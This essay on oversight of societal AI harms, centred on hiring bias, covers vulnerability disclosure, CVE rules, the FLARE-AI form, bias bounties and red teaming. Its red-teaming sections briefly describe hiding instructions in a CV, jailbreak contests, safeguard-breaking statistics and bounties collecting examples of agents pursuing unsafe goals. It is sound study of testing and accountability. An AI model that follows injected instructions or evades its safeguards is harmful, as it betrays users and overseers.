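The societal resilience team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) monitors some of AI's societal harms. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. Only the last already has a British body with powers over the whole system, the Financial Policy Committee. For the other three, the team has to persuade somebody else to act. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* also announced grants of up to £200,000 each for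 20 outside projects.

The EU has real powers, but it applies them to risks from particular models rather than to harms that no single actor causes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "systemic risks" for risks to society "beyond the capabilities of individual models". It notes that the EU's AI Act instead applies the term to particular models, based on criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three usually involve a person with bad intentions, and the fourth involves a model that escapes control. The code also asks developers to consider other risks to society, but it is voluntary and addresses each developer separately.

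The AI Office enforces the act and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use this power to deal with a dangerous model, but it can do much less about harm that arises when five employers use a safe model in the same way.

The systemic risks chapter of the 2026 international report (Bengio et al.) covers only jobs and human autonomy. It cites studies in Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. A company may save money by hiring fewer beginners, but if every company does so, fewer people will gain the experience that all the companies need later. On autonomy, the chapter cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. The report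 makes no policy recommendations and describes data on how people use AI as scarce.

### Are these political questions?

One view is that no technical body should own such harms, because dealing with them means choosing between people's interests. Bengio and colleagues note that the same uses of AI often both raise productivity and create risks for workers. How many jobs to protect, and how much everyone else should give up to protect them, is a question for elected politicians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call safety a political challenge as well as a technical one, and think that many structural risks need countries or companies to act together.

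This argument is strongest for gradual disempowerment, where people disagree about what a good outcome would be. According to the Alignment Forum post, for instance, handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement. An unelected committee would have no authority to settle that disagreement.

The argument is weaker for hiring. Parliament gave the Financial Policy Committee its objective and its powers, and the committee decides when to use them. Legislators could likewise decide how much repeated rejection to tolerate and leave a regulator to measure it. At present they would have little evidence, since the best figures come from one vendor that chose to share its data. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

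## Can vulnerability disclosure take in bias and other flaws that are not security bugs?

Evidence that a hiring tool is unfair is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Software security uses coordinated disclosure for this, in which the person who finds a weakness reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. Researchers have proposed ways to extend this system to AI models that discriminate or invent facts, and in 2026 a group of them released a working reporting form. People can now use the form to report bias, but recipients are not required to act on the reports.

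### From finding a bug to fixing it

Suppose an employer runs the job-ranking software on its own computers, and a researcher finds that changing a number in a web address opens any applicant's CV. Disclosure would usually follow six steps.

| Step | What happens | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The researcher opens a stranger's CV | One successful attempt proves that the bug exists |
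| Report | The researcher tells the vendor privately | The vendor is easy to identify, accepts reports and will not sue |
| Confirm | The vendor's engineers repeat the attempt | The software behaves the same way every time, and everyone agrees that this behaviour is wrong |
| Assign an identifier | The bug gets a number in a public catalogue | It is a security weakness in a particular product |
| Fix | The vendor writes a patch | There is faulty code to replace |
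| Publish | The vendor and the researcher release the details, and employers install the patch | Secrecy protected users until the patch was ready |

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures for nearly three decades. It observes that most makers of ordinary software and most researchers now accept a delay before publication. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe 90 days as standard. Researchers at Google waited that long before publishing a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data.

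The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, an international catalogue that began in 1999. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, where every entry needs a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools also look for numbered bugs. The people responsible for fixing weaknesses can therefore miss one that has no number.

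### Where bias breaks the steps

Anyone can check the CV leak with one attempt, but bias shows up only across many cases. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss the occasional email, so a report of one missed email is of little use. A rejected applicant with one CV could not show a gap as small as the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. A researcher would have to test about 1,000 pairs of CVs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

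Statistical evidence is also easier to dispute. Cattell and colleagues warn that a reporter may submit only the examples that support the claim, and that a vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

Even a vendor that accepts the report may have nothing to patch. It might have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its intended use, and it needs to know the cause to choose between these. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that finding causes takes activity logs, system documentation and other information that outsiders rarely have. Developers can struggle to find the cause too. When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. A gap in hiring scores could likewise come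 from the model, the vendor's instructions to it or the employer's past decisions.

The severity of flaws like bias is also hard to rate. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which bases its score on damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A biased tool that runs smoothly would therefore score zero, much as it would on NIST's scale.

The model's developer, the hiring tool's vendor and the employer may also share responsibility. Security has a precedent for flaws in shared components. Spring and colleagues explain that if a communications protocol has a weakness that leaves no secure way to use it, every product built on it shares a single CVE number, which makes clear that the protocol's designers must fix the weakness. A model's developer could argue that this precedent does not apply because a careful vendor could have corrected the scores.

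CERT/CC has run into the problem of shared components in its own AI work. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI incident team at CERT/CC's parent institute, says that people who spot a problem in one model do not check whether other vendors' products share it, and often tell only one vendor. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that many difficulties the centre first saw in internet-connected devices also apply to AI.

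The case for secrecy is also weaker with bias. Keeping the CV leak quiet for 90 days stops thieves from using it before the patch is ready. Thieves have nothing to gain from a tool that marks down women, and the tool scores more applicants every day the bias stays secret. A short delay would still give the vendor time to check the statistics, which matters if the report might be wrong.

### Does the CVE programme accept flaws that are not security bugs?

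Vulnerability disclosure generally does not take in bias and other flaws that are not security bugs, although AI systems themselves are eligible. The CVE Program's podcast, We Speak CVE, describes the programme's numbering as technology neutral, and Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025, including attacks on AI models and weaknesses in their supply chains. But the programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise against counting behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. A biased score does not fit any of the rules' examples of impact, which are an attacker gaining access, a system becoming less available, and other violations of security policy.

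The rules could allow bias to count as a vulnerability in one limited case. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, the other organisations that assign numbers should agree. A supplier could therefore write equal treatment into its security policy and declare a biased model vulnerable. But it would gain little from doing so, and the programme still describes its subject as technical cybersecurity.

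Companies are making the same distinction. OpenAI (2025) can assign CVE numbers to bugs in its own products, but it excludes invented facts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and directs reports of them to other channels. Nvidia argues that bias is a statistical behaviour of a model and that developers must deal with it when they design applications. Nvidia supplies models as well as chips, so this would leave much of the work to its customers. A working group that reports to the CVE Board also thinks most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models, though it was writing about security issues such as prompt injection.

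There are practical reasons to keep bias out of vulnerability disclosure. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), people who handle vulnerability reports said their workloads were rising sharply, partly because AI tools now produce many duplicate, mistaken or invented findings. Each bias report would also need a statistical review, and few of these staff have experience assessing discrimination. But if bias is excluded, a reported bias gets no CVE number, so it does not reach the databases and scanning tools that prompt organisations to act.

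### Judging a model by its own documentation

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would state that intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing what a model is for and how well it works.

Suppose the hiring vendor promises in its card that the tool ranks equally qualified men and women equally. A researcher submits CVs and scores that seem to contradict this. The vendor checks whether the data support the researcher's claim, and then whether the card covers it. If the vendor rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data. Once a flaw is accepted, the disclosure system keeps the test data and reruns the test on later versions of the tool, in case the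 problem returns.

A vendor that promises less would have fewer flaws under this definition. Cattell and colleagues partly solve this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use into scope even if the developer never planned for it. They also note that a promise of no bias at all would make the smallest gap a violation, and suggest that the panel might not count a gap within industry standards as one. The panel would then decide how much bias is acceptable, which discrimination law leaves to legislators and courts.

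Organisers tested the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, the filter that screened its inputs and outputs. The organisers had deliberately put exaggerated claims in the documentation. Each report had to give evidence of an important problem that contradicted the documentation. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

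The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known type of failure instead of a pattern. To keep people interested, the organisers added $50 awards for good single examples alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants produced so many jailbreaks that by the end of the first day a single jailbreak no longer qualified. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to collect systematic evidence and won $2,350.

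That is encouraging for bias reporting, because it shows that hackers can quickly learn to build a statistical case if somebody helps them. It is less encouraging that most submissions were attempts to defeat the safeguards, even though the rules welcomed any failure to match the documentation. Opening a security event to every kind of flaw did not lead most participants to look for harms that involve no attacker.

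OLMo's documentation implied that it could give legal advice, and one participant with a background in policy research showed it doing so, sometimes with invented information. Lawyers had already submitted fictitious cases from other chatbots to courts, with no attacker involved. The judges responded to the participant's finding by changing the documentation to rule out legal advice, which may deter a careful lawyer but does not improve the model's answers. A hiring vendor could similarly warn that scores may differ between men and women, but a rejected applicant would probably never see the warning, even if the employer did.

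McGregor and colleagues draw two other lessons that apply to hiring. Documentation should describe the whole system, because participants could not see that the event had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. Judges also need expertise in a report's subject, so reports on hiring would need judges who know statistics and employment law. The trial did not test the independent panel, since the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner.

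### Protecting the people who test

Researchers also need to know that testing will not get them into trouble. Carnegie Mellon University traces the 2026 reporting form to a 2024 workshop, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. Shayne Longpre and colleagues developed these ideas in a 2025 paper that argued for reports from independent outsiders and for legal protection for those who file them.

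They want a safe harbour, which protects people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. In software security, such protections and the trust behind them took decades to develop. Testing for bias may be especially risky, because a researcher who submits 1,000 pairs of invented CVs could be breaking a vendor's terms of use. A vendor's promise not to sue would help, but Cattell and colleagues warn that relying on the owner's permission can undermine a researcher's independence. McGregor and colleagues therefore want public policy to protect independent testers even where a company has no reporting programme.

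### One form for many recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Four accepted only vulnerabilities and a fifth only security incidents, so a report of bias would have fallen outside the scope of five of the 12. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Nine systems offered a route to public disclosure, eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports.

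Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who file reports wanted a short form, but recipients wanted detail. The resulting form, FLARE-AI, is free to use. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to each case.

It also uses a broader definition of a flaw than Cattell and colleagues do. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a stated or unstated security policy. Longpre and colleagues keep almost the same wording but extend it to policies on safety and undesirable effects. Because the policy can be unstated, a system can have a flaw even if its vendor has promised nothing about it.

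Suppose a researcher has tested the hiring tool and found that it favours men. FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm? If employers use the tool, it has probably cost some women interviews, but the researcher tested invented applicants and cannot point to a real one. "Yes" would lead to a report of a real-world incident, and "no" to a report of a hazard.
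- Could someone with bad intent use it? An employer who wanted to avoid hiring women might choose the tool for its bias, but the researcher would more likely answer "no". "Yes" would bring up questions about attackers.
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? Here the answer is "no". "Yes" would block the submission and direct the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

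The attacker is still in the form, but only to determine which questions come next, and a flaw without one stays in scope.

The researcher then identifies the tool and describes the bias. The form has separate severity ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, included after academics pointed out that a harm can be minor for each person and serious at scale. These ratings suit a small gap in hiring scores much better than a security score does. FLARE-AI's labels for the flaw itself fit less well because they come from OWASP's lists, which have no entry for discrimination.

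FLARE-AI then suggests recipients. If the researcher names the underlying model, these include its developer, along with relevant coordinators and incident databases. The researcher can send the report to any of them or download it and send it independently. But an outsider may not know which model a hiring vendor uses. Longpre and colleagues also do not include employers or equality regulators among the kinds of recipient they describe, and none of the 32 organisations they consulted was an equality regulator.

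*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports a related idea, letting organisations subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for example, could follow reports about its Llama models, and government agencies could follow those about cybersecurity. If there were a tag for discrimination, an equality regulator could receive reports about hiring tools without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain.

### Does a report create an owner?

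FLARE-AI cannot require anyone to act on a report. Carnegie Mellon University says that reports sent to CERT/CC go to its experts, who arrange disclosure with the affected companies "if warranted". Since CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability depends on a security policy, its experts could reasonably decide that a biased hiring tool is outside their scope. An incident database could publish the report, but changing the tool would be up to the vendor, and the scheme would not require the vendor to test the claim or even reply.

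A report can still make a difference because an applicant who later sues may be able to use it to show that the vendor knew about the bias. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so the researcher or a recipient would have to keep a copy. Longpre and colleagues have no results yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Cattell and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process, and that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies. A similar law for hiring tools could require vendors to respond to reports of bias, test each claim by a deadline and publish the results. It would also need to name a regulator to enforce these duties, because CERT/CC and the CVE programme coordinate companies but cannot penalise them.

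## Do bug bounties work for bias?

A researcher who tests a hiring tool on 1,000 pairs of CVs and reports the results through FLARE-AI earns nothing. Hundreds of companies and public bodies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of qualifying security flaws. A bias bounty pays for evidence that an AI system treats some people worse than others.

Bias bounties have uncovered real biases, but they are rare. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes, all run by American organisations and launched between 2021 and 2024. Twitter was the only company to run one on its own AI tool.

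### Twitter's one-week contest

Twitter used a model to predict which part of a picture people would look at first, then cropped the picture around that spot. In 2020 users complained that the cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model was unfair, and in May 2021 the company began showing standard photos uncropped on phones, according to a Twitter post republished by Predictive Analytics World.

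That summer Twitter gave outsiders the model, its cropping code and a week to find other harms. The contest, part of the hacking conference DEF CON, applied a security method to bias, but Twitter did not make bias its security department's job. The department did not run the contest, and Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) warned that bias reports sent to the company's existing security bounty would be closed as "Not Applicable".

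Entrants had to explain the harm and supply code that let four judges reproduce it. The scoring rules covered both accidents and attacks. Unintentional harms from ordinary pictures earned more points than intentional harms from doctored ones. Stereotyping, denigration and underrepresentation earned more than psychological, economic or reputational harm. The judges then adjusted the score for severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. They also considered how likely an unintentional harm was and how little skill an intentional one required.

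The $3,500 first prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that he generated realistic faces with different features and found that the model preferred people who looked slim, young and light-skinned. The company HALT AI came second for showing that the model cropped out elderly and disabled people. DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People* reports that other winners found it favoured Latin script over Arabic, and lighter-skinned emoji over darker-skinned ones.

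The contest was therefore a cheap way to find bias. For $7,000 in prizes, Twitter learned about problems with age, disability and language that went beyond its published analysis. The contest did much less to fix those problems, since Twitter had already started to abandon automatic cropping. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, called the model a "relatively unimportant algorithm" and pointed out that the systems for ranking posts and targeting advertising remained closed. Kulynych objected that harm often comes from a product's design, which the company may not want to change. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

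### What security bounties can teach

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that researches harm from AI, published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, by Josh Kenway and colleagues. Kenway's team found that companies were already using bounties for problems other than security. Rockstar Games, for example, had used one to find reliability failures, specifically systematic errors in software that flags cheating players.

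Kenway and colleagues also criticised Twitter for giving more points for harms that affected more people, which discourages entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. Twitter did not reward the users who had first noticed the racial bias, nor did it publish the winners' scores.

They mainly warn that a bounty is only one part of a working security department. A company also needs what they call "digestive systems", meaning staff and procedures to assess reports and act on them. Without these, a company that sells hiring software could pay for proof that its tool marks down women and then do nothing. It might also be able to keep the proof secret, because bounty platforms typically let the company decide whether to publish a finding. Twitter did better by letting entrants publish after a set time.

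### Later contests

The US Defense Department ran a bias bounty in 2024 on a language model it might use. Entrants typed questions into a chat window and looked for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups. The department offered $24,000 in prizes and required no coding experience. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first prize after finding that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!". The department said it would hold a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about one.

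Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind Twitter's contest, now leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In May 2024, with support from Google's charitable arm, Humane Intelligence launched the first of ten planned contests. It covered factual errors and misleading answers as well as bias. Beginners wrote prompts to draw out harmful answers, and judges scored each entry on how many of its prompts worked and how varied the prompts were. Advanced entrants built software to predict which prompts would produce harmful answers.

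The next two contests had even less to do with finding faults in existing AI. One asked entrants to build a detector for extremist images, and the other, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about where to plant trees. Entrants in all three contests worked with datasets instead of a company's model, so they were not reporting faults to a vendor that could fix them.

### A bounty that repairs the model

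Judging written entries is slow. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a bounty that checks submissions automatically and corrects the model at the same time. Suppose the hiring tool predicts whether each applicant would do the job well, and its loss is the share of predictions that turn out wrong. The bounty works as follows:

1. A hunter submits a rule g that picks out a group, such as applicants over 55, and a model h that is supposed to predict better for that group.
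2. The organiser tests the old model and h on data that the hunters cannot see. Suppose that applicants over 55 make up 10% of the total, and that h cuts their loss from 0.30 to 0.20.
3. The organiser multiplies the group's share by the drop in its loss: 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01.
4. If the result is at least a threshold ε, the organiser accepts the submission. With ε set at 0.01, this one just qualifies.
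5. The tool then uses h for applicants over 55 and the old model for everyone else.

Since nothing changes for the other 90% of applicants, the overall loss falls by 0.01. Every accepted submission lowers the loss by at least ε, so if the loss lies between 0 and 1, the organiser can accept at most 1/ε submissions, or 100 in this example. If the tool starts with a loss of 0.30, the limit is 30. An organiser who pays $1,000 for each reduction of 0.01 would then owe at most $30,000.

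Requiring a better model also screens out groups for which no improvement is possible. For example, any face recognition system will do badly on blurry photographs. But the requirement makes the hunter do some of the vendor's work. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest software that would train g and h automatically from the hunter's examples of bad predictions.

### When one fix undoes another

A later fix can harm a group that an earlier one helped. Suppose the next hunter submits a model that predicts better for women overall but worse for women over 55. The newest fix takes priority, so women over 55 get this model instead of the one designed for older applicants, and the loss for applicants over 55 may rise again.

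After each change, the organiser therefore compares the model with all its earlier versions on every group that hunters have already identified. If an earlier version did sufficiently better on one of those groups, the organiser restores that version for that group. These repairs also reduce the overall loss, so they count towards the limit on changes and the process must end.

The protection is approximate because a repair must clear a threshold, ε. Under the guarantee, a group's loss can still rise above its previous best by up to ε divided by the group's share. For applicants over 55, that is 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10, as much as they gained in the first place. A lower threshold would protect them better but require more data.

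The bounty already requires a lot of data. The organiser has only a sample of applicants, and hunters may find models that fit the sample by luck. To rule this out, the paper doubles the limit on accepted changes to 2/ε and gives a formula for a large enough sample. With ε at 0.01, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 690 million test cases. A hiring vendor is unlikely to know the job performance of that many applicants, though the formula covers the worst case and a smaller sample may work well in practice.

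### What a loss cannot measure

The formula discourages work on small minorities, just as Twitter's scoring did. If a group's loss is 0.30 and ε is 0.01, the group must make up at least 3.3% of applicants to qualify, even if the new model never makes a mistake.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct bias that comes from collecting the wrong data. If managers have underrated women for years, a tool that repeats their judgements will look accurate, and a fairer model will seem to make more errors. The method also aims for the best possible predictions for each group, not equal outcomes, so a hiring tool could pass every check and still fail the four-fifths rule.

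Some harms have no agreed loss. For example, there is no correct way to crop a picture of two people, so the method could not have assessed Kulynych's finding about beauty standards unless somebody had decided what a fair crop was. Human judges could assess the finding, but they also had to decide how serious the harm was.

### Two trials with students

In a first trial, 83 students in 36 teams looked for groups for which a model performed badly. The best teams combined their own judgement with automated searches. One of the most successful teams cut its model's error from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 steps. The first two steps, which introduced separate models for men and women, produced about 97% of the improvement, so the search for less obvious groups added little to overall accuracy.

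In a larger trial in 2023, 139 students predicted people's incomes from census data. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Diversified Ensembling* that only 11 of 45 teams got a change accepted into the shared model. That model ended up only slightly more accurate than the best team's own. One team automated its guesses and sent in 3,137 of the 6,914 submissions, which created a long queue for everyone else. The researchers recommend limiting daily submissions, and paying more for later discoveries because the easy improvements are found first.

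### What companies pay for now

Google cited the potential for unfair bias and invented facts as reasons for extending its bug bounties to AI in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program*. But Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products* shows that the rules excluded invented facts and directed reports of them to a separate channel. Google kept this division when it launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme also excludes alignment issues, and that Google considers a bounty the wrong way to handle problems with content.

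OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it launched a safety bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of an AI agent performing a harmful action if the harm is plausible and material (OpenAI, 2026). This category does not require an attacker, so a report about a misaligned agent could qualify. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Bias in a hiring model might fail that test, because fixing it can mean retraining the model.

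Anthropic's reporting form accepts only vulnerabilities, according to the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

| Programme | Bias | Unreliable answers | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI bounty | Not a listed category | No: separate channel | No |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Only case by case | Only case by case | Yes, if an agent's action could cause material harm |
| Anthropic's reporting form | No | No | Only if it amounts to a vulnerability |

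The largest rewards also show what companies prioritise. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* offers $50,000, about seven times Twitter's entire prize fund, for a single prompt that reliably defeats its safeguards against biological misuse.

Outside organisations can pay for reports of failures that companies exclude from their own bounties. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, which received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. The bounty was meant to collect clear examples that would raise public awareness, so it could succeed without any developer fixing a model.

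### Who looks, and who gets paid?

A bounty pays for results, so hunters have reason to choose flaws they can demonstrate quickly. A jailbreak may take one prompt, while demonstrating a small hiring bias takes a statistical study that may find nothing. To qualify for OpenAI's bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time. A bias that changes one hiring decision in 50 could not meet a standard like that, even though it might affect thousands of people.

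Hunters are also paid only if they succeed. About 25 participants in Twitter's contest received nothing. One entrant, whose *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* found that the model favoured cheap rooms and expensive objects, said the short deadline had limited the tests. A fixed fee for a competent study would work better for bias, because a careful finding of no bias is also useful to an employer.

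People harmed by a biased system are poorly placed to win bounties. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners had technical backgrounds, even where the rules did not require them. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has no access to the model. Taking part can also be risky. Queer participants in a workshop that Kucenko and colleagues describe worried that reporting bias could expose their identities. They also saw a conflict of interest when companies run their own bounties, and wanted the affected communities to own the bounties.

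Companies have less reason to pay for reports of bias than for reports of security flaws. A stolen database hurts the company that lost it, but Kayser-Bril notes that the victims of algorithmic bias are not paying customers and that regulators rarely enforce the rules. A bias report may also force the company to rebuild its model. The research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, but Kucenko and colleagues found that none had followed Twitter in testing its own AI this way.

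A public body could pay instead, as the Defense Department did. An equality regulator that ran a bounty on hiring tools would avoid the company's conflict of interest and could set aside prizes for harm to small groups. It would still need a legal right to test the vendor's model and the power to order a change when a hunter found bias.

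## Can red teaming find harms that need no adversary?

In red teaming, a company or public body picks the target and assigns people to make it fail, whereas a bug bounty relies on outsiders who choose what to look for. Red teaming can uncover harms that need no adversary, as long as some testers behave like ordinary users. But it is a poor way to learn how often a harm happens, which is what matters for a small bias in hiring scores.

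*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces the name to Prussian army war games, which used blue pieces for the army's own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. The term had broadened considerably by 2023, when a US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws. The order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gave examples that included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. The government has since rescinded it.

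### Three activities that share a name

Someone who is red teaming the job-ranking tool might be doing any of these:

- Attacking its safeguards. The tester hides instructions in a CV, or tries to talk the tool into revealing another applicant's file.
- Probing it as an ordinary user. The tester submits honest CVs, as a recruiter would, and looks for strange results, such as a very low score for a nurse who took two years off to raise a child.
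- Measuring its normal behaviour. The tester runs thousands of ordinary CVs and counts who gets through.

Testing a hiring tool by attacking its safeguards can miss discrimination. If a tester tells the tool to reject every woman and it refuses, the safeguard has worked, but the tool may still shortlist women less often than men when nobody tells it to.

### What one failure proves

Suppose the tool misreads one CV in 10,000 and scores it as if it were blank. At two million CVs a year, that ruins 200 applications. The chance of seeing no failure in n ordinary trials is 0.9999ⁿ. For a tester to be 95% sure of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

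n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000 trials

A team that ran 2,500 trials would have only a 22% chance of seeing the failure. A skilled tester who guesses that unusual file formats cause trouble might find it in an afternoon. This speed is the main advantage of red teaming, but once testers aim at a weakness, their success rate no longer measures how often ordinary applicants run into it.

Even when a failure turns up in ordinary use, it gives only a vague idea of how often such failures happen. One failure in 30,000 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 5,400 and one in 1.2 million.

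Showing bias takes a different calculation. Suppose the tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women. The number of applicants a tester needs from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unbiased tool would fail the test about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five.

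Detecting smaller gaps takes far more cases. If about half of all applicants passed, an auditor would need about 8,700 real applicants from each group to detect a gap of 2.12 points, the size Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. Swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs cuts this to about 1,000 pairs, because it removes other differences between applicants.

A single transcript, however striking, can prove that a failure is possible but cannot establish a failure rate or a bias. If the failure is a leak of applicants' files, knowing that it can happen is reason enough to act.

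### Attack contests

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacking conference. About 2,200 people tested eight companies' language models in more than 17,000 conversations. They earned points for making the models fail on topics including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

The organisers therefore included failures that need no attacker, such as invented facts, but the participants were trying to produce them. Coaxing a model into a false statement shows that the model can make it but doesn't show how often a student asking an honest question would receive it. The flaw-reporting trial at DEF CON a year later tried to correct this by asking for patterns, but most entrants still submitted single examples.

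Later contests are much larger but have the same limit. Gray Swan, a security company, pays members of the public to attack AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. These figures help compare how well models resist determined people, but they would not help an employer estimate how a model treats honest applicants.

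### Testers who imitate ordinary users

Microsoft's AI red team began in 2018 by looking for traditional security weaknesses and has since broadened its work, which supports the view that security methods can be applied more widely. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations since 2021, covering over 100 products. The team plans each test around an "actor" whom the testers imitate, who can be a scammer or a typical chatbot user.

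In one operation described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers posed as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone deliberately seeks it. They add that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and overlooks failures "by accident". However, their own form for the distressed-user test still classifies part of it as "Defense Evasion", a term for an attacker's tactic.

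In another operation, the team looked for gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts that left gender open, such as a secretary talking to a boss, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating each prompt gives more evidence of bias than a single picture would. But even a generator that drew male and female bosses equally often could easily produce anything from 36% to 64% men in 50 images. The method can therefore expose a strong stereotype but would miss a gap of five percentage points.

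Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that after seeing a single harmful answer, they are unsure how likely it is to recur, why the model gave it, and sometimes whether it counts as harmful. Their team's job is only to identify risks, so it does not own the ones it finds. The product teams have the resources to fix them.

### NIST's pilot with ordinary users

In a 2024 pilot called ARIA, NIST compared red teaming with other tests of the same AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, each for one or more of three tasks: planning a trip, planning a meal, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

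Each task was a harmless substitute for a serious risk. Plot spoilers stood for private or dangerous information, false travel advice stood for confident errors in general, and recipes that ignored a user's diet stood for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. The recipes are a weak substitute, because a tester can see that a single recipe containing peanuts is wrong for someone with an allergy but cannot see bias in a single low score for a woman.

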